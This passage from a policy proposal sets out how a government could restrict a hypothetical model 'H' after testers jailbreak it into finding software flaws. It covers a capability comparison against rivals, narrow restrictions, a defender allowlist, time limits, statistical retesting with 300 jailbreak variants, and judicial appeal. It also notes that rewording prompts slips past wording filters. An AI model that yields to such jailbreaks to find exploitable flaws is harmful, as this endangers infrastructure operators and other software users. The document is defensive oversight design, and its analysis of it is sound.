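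**Evidence and comparison.** The testers use the jailbreak to have H look for flaws in 40 programs whose flaws only they know. H finds the flaws in 26 of them, while the best rival model on the market finds 9 and the best downloadable model finds 7, so H adds a serious danger. Had H found only 10, shutting it down would have protected almost nobody, and the lab could have fixed the jailbreak on an ordinary schedule. Anthropic's comparison in June covered only the flaws in Amazon's report. The testers also try the jailbreak on rival models, and any that scores close to 26 gets the same order, so that the order doesn't look like a grudge against one company.

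Officials look for the smallest restriction that works. A filter for the reported wording fails because reworded prompts still get through. Switching off code analysis for unverified customers brings H down to 8 of 40, about the same as its rivals, so the order requires that and leaves the rest of the service running. Unlike the June letter, the order applies to unverified users of every nationality. It also covers the website, the app and the API, so that the lab can't restrict only the most visible one, as xAI did. If no partial restriction works, the lab has to withdraw the public version.

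Defenders such as water companies and security teams would be put on a list agreed in advance, and would keep full access to the model from the first hour of an intervention. Anthropic's partners lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks, even though officials later approved many of them by name. If officials distrusted one organisation, they could remove it from the list, as Anthropic did with the South Korean telecoms company.

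Within two days of issuing an order, the government would publish the type of danger, the comparison with other models and the conditions for lifting the order, but keep the prompts secret. A second agency would have to confirm the order within three days, much as the Garante's panel has to ratify its president's emergency orders. Commerce needed no such confirmation in June. The order would lapse after 14 days unless new tests justified an extension, and could not last more than three months in total. This limit would prevent officials from keeping a model offline just because nobody wants to take responsibility for its return.

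To have the order lifted, the lab submits a fix, and the testers then have three working days to try 300 variants of the jailbreak, all new to the lab. The order ends if no more than three succeed, a result that would let the testers be 95% confident that fewer than about 2.6% of such attempts would work. The test allows a few successes because zero may be impossible. If the testers miss the deadline, the order ends anyway. The lab therefore knows exactly what result will end the order, whereas neither Indonesia nor Malaysia gave xAI a measurable target. The testers also send 300 harmless coding requests and publish how many the new safeguards block, a figure that Anthropic never gave for its June classifier.

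**Retests after release.** The testers return after one, three and six months, and whenever the lab loosens the relevant safeguards. They use fresh prompts each time and publish how many succeed. Volkswagen's recall appeared to fix its cars until California retested them, and the Garante found Replika's age check still deficient two years after its order. If H fails a retest, the restriction on code analysis returns without a new investigation. Regular testing also lets the lab remove filters that prove unnecessary, as Anthropic did with many of its biology blocks.

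The lab or an affected customer could appeal to a judge with security clearance, who would see the secret evidence and rule within five days. The restriction would stay in force during the appeal, but the judge could narrow or end it. Legion's ordinary lawsuit had little chance of helping customers in time. In Italy, a court annulled OpenAI's fine almost three years after the order that had taken its service offline there.

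The design depends on skilled testers available at short notice, and on a government that can punish the lab for refusing. It also depends on the lab keeping control of the model. If H were open-weight, the testers would have to compare it with its rivals before the lab published the weights.
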